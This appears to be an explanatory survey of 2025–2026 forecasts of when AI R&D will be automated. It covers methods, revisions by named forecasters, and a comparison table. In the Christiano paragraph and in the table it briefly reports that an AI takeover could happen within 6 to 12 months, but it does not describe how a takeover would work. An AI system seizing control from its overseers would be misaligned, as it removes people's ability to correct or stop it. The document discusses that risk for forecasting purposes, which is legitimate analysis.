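In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. The method they now preferred starts from the coding speed-up $u$ that AI gives engineers and assumes that $u-1$ grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put $u$ at 2, its value for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of $u-1$ at five months. The wait is then

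$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \times 5 \text{ months} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which ends in the spring of 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would shorten the wait to about 15 months. Kokotajlo chose the longer figure partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt.

The largest change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration that large by November had a chance of under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The acceleration came five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although reality had been behind the scenario on most other measures.

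All the group's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They supported the new dates with several methods. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration. They got mid-2028 by extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is done by AI. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and a later date when they also required AI's effect to have been small in May.

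This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods draw heavily on METR's assessment of one company and on that company's own reports. With Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.4 rather than 1.7, and the simulations that match it would show slower progress. Lifland and his colleagues wrote the update quickly because it was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

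### Greenblatt and the steady-progress forecast

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt also moved his dates later. At the start of the year, he gave full automation of AI R&D a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out in August, he lowered these chances to about 15% and 45%.

His forecast had three stages. AI would have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, then automate research engineering, and then automate the rest of AI R&D. He gave the first stage about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028, because that would require horizons to double every 96 days on average. He expected automating research engineering to take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI R&D to take another three months to a year and a half.

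Greenblatt expected progress over the next year or two to feel about as fast as it had in the previous two years, with horizons doubling every 170 days. That rate would take GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours to about 15 hours by November 2026. METR's new measurements suggest a horizon closer to 40 hours and a doubling time of about 110 days. Growth in 2026 was much closer to the rate he had thought unlikely than to the one he expected.

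Greenblatt also had doubts about AI's effect on research. The AI Futures Project's August update cites his private estimate that AI was making research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive, far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a similar speed-up for engineers, of 1.6 times, makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

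*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from his organization, Redwood Research, shows how much the survey would have mattered if it had been right. Its guess for the true speed-up was about 1.55 times, and it forecast an automated coder in about four years and AI as good as people at AI R&D in about five. If researchers really were working four times as fast, those waits would shrink to about 1.3 and 2.5 years. In that case, the post's best guess was that AI would be improving 1.75 times as fast, close to what the AI Futures Project derived from METR's report in November. Anyone who accepted both the post's reasoning and METR's estimate would have to make their dates much earlier.

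### Christiano, Patel and the slower forecasts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once wrote a well-known argument that AI would take off slowly. In November 2026 he gave three days of talks on the state of AI and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He said only that a takeover could happen in that time, so the 6 to 12 months can't be read as his median forecast.

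Patel himself changed his mind within a few months. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He was influenced by METR's report and by how quickly AI had advanced in fields where its answers can be checked, such as mathematics. His argument therefore assumes that AI will advance similarly in AI research, although much of that research lacks quick feedback.

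Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast later that month. According to Patel's summary of the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not very large, and that even a 20% chance called for serious preparation.

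The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, so it hadn't seen METR's assessment of Anthropic.

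Forecasters also disagree about whether that assessment should have changed anyone's mind. Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates was right but overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He thinks many of the people who revised their dates in November were catching up with evidence they had neglected. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can make a date much earlier or later.

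### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median, or probability by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | August 2022 | AI does most tasks in machine-learning research | about 2040 |
| Greenblatt | Start of 2025 | Full automation of AI R&D | start of 2033 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | TED-AI | 2031 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI R&D | 45% by the start of 2033 |
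| Lifland | November 2025 | TED-AI | 2035 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
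| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, all forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, all forecasters | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
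| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

These dates can be compared directly only when they refer to the same milestone. Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder is about twenty years earlier than the panel's dates, but both could be right, because AI could write all of a company's code in 2028 and still take two decades to surpass the best lawyers, accountants and teachers. Nor can a date for one milestone be converted into a date for another by adding a fixed number of years. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, because the intelligence explosion sometimes stalls until more computing power becomes available.

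Before August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. Since then, they have been forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. So if governments or companies paused development in 2027 and no automated researcher appeared that year, that wouldn't show that the group was wrong.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. Erdil's median is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In December 2025, Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

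Even when the same person revises a date for the same milestone, the change is weaker evidence about AI than a new measurement. Between April and November 2025, Lifland moved his median date for TED-AI four years later, but AI didn't become less capable in those months. Forecasters also influence one another, as Kokotajlo's deference to his colleagues shows. The November revisions had largely the same source, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

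A revised forecast is more informative when it keeps the original method and replaces guesses with measurements. Davidson's forecasting model estimated how much computation advanced AI needs using the same approach as Cotra's biological anchors, and added the effect of AI on research. With his original settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data.
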